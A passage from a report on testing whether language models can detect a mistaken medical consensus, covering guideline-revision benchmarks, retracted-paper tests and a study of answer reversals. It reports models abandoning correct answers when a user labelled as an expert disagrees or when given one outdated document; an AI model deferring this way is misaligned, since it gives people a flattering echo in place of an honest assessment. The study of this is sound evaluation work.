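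This may be one of the easiest ways to get a first result on the consensus test. The reviews date from 2000 to 2024, which the yearly vintage models cover, and an abstract should usually fit into even ChronoGPT's small context window. The tester would choose a model version with a cutoff before the new evidence, give it the abstract of the earlier review, and ask whether the conclusion will stand.

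A Cochrane conclusion isn't always the consensus of the field, so the tester would still have to compare it with guidelines from the same years. The verdicts on the control questions would also need checking. Vladika and colleagues corrected the verdicts of all 512 changed questions by hand, but a language model assigned the others. In a sample of 100 questions from the whole collection, 8% of the verdicts were wrong. A similar error rate among the controls would produce some apparent false alarms.

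Models do better when they can read the new guidance. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, built ChronoEvo from 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the earlier recommendation and text from the updated guideline, and asked for the new recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and applied the revision in full, including details such as the dose and patient group.

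| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The last column makes the models look worse than they are, because an incomplete answer can still be correct. Two physicians examined 300 answers and found that 144 did not fully apply the revision, but only 61 of those were clinically wrong. Qwen3-4B, the model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, had the most trouble when a revision replaced one recommendation with another. It recognised 94.5% of these replacements but fully applied only 41.1%. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely changed how often it fully applied the revision.

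These results are weak evidence about whether a model could flag a mistaken consensus, because the updated guideline states the experts' new position and the model only has to follow it. GPT-5.5 made the opposite error in the study of outdated documents described in the first section, where one old document was enough to make it abandon most of its correct medical answers. A simple explanation for both findings is that models tend to adopt the position of whatever authoritative text they receive. In the consensus test, most of that text comes from people who accept the consensus, so a model with this tendency would probably accept it too.

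In a harder version of ChronoEvo, the model would see the trials that led to the revision, but not the new guideline, and judge whether the old recommendation should stand. The test would also need to include, as controls, recommendations that survived an update. Only 148 of the 1,709 revisions are removals or replacements, the types most likely to include real reversals, so the set would be much smaller.

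Tests using retracted papers show whether models mention published doubts without being asked. Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or seriously questioned, 30 times each. ChatGPT did not mention the retractions or concerns in any of its 6,510 responses. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar example, in which the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered confidently without properly accounting for later corrections to the research.

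ChatGPT might have done better if the question had mentioned retraction. Even so, its failure to mention it suggests that the ministry shouldn't read much into the absence of a warning it didn't ask for. A tester should likewise ask about every claim directly, and should not assume that a model supports the consensus because it didn't object while discussing something else. Retractions are a poor test of judgment, though, because identifying one depends on recall, and fraud or a mistake in the data may leave no trace in the paper itself.

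### Disagreeing with people labelled as experts

A model that flags a consensus has to disagree with people identified as experts. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tested how much the "expert" label matters by letting models change their answers after either an anonymous source or an expert disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra reversed its answer 6.8 percentage points more often when the disagreement came from an expert. The difference was 2.8 points for Grok 4.5 and 2.35 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the label changed Claude Opus 4.8's rate by less than a point. With at most 250 questions per model, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

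GPT-4o mini, an older model, was more sensitive to the expert label. On 224 medical questions in July 2026, it reversed 15% of its answers after anonymous disagreement and 24% after expert disagreement. The January figures were almost the same.

Deferring to experts is often sensible, so a model that does this isn't necessarily making a mistake. But mentioning experts in the prompt could stop a model from flagging a claim that it doubts on the evidence. The prompt suggested earlier could have this effect, because it begins by stating that medical authorities accept the claim. Nobody seems to have tested this with vintage models, or on claims that experts later abandoned.

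The tester could ask about each claim twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that asks only how likely the claim is to be true. If a model flags the old theory of ulcers only with the second prompt, it probably detected the weak evidence but gave more weight to the experts when answering the first. If it doesn't flag the theory with either prompt, deference to the experts is unlikely to be the main reason. The second prompt may also be more useful to the ministry, which already knows what its specialists think. If the system has lowered its doubts because the specialists don't share them, officials who then weigh its answer against the specialists' advice are counting the specialists' opinion twice.
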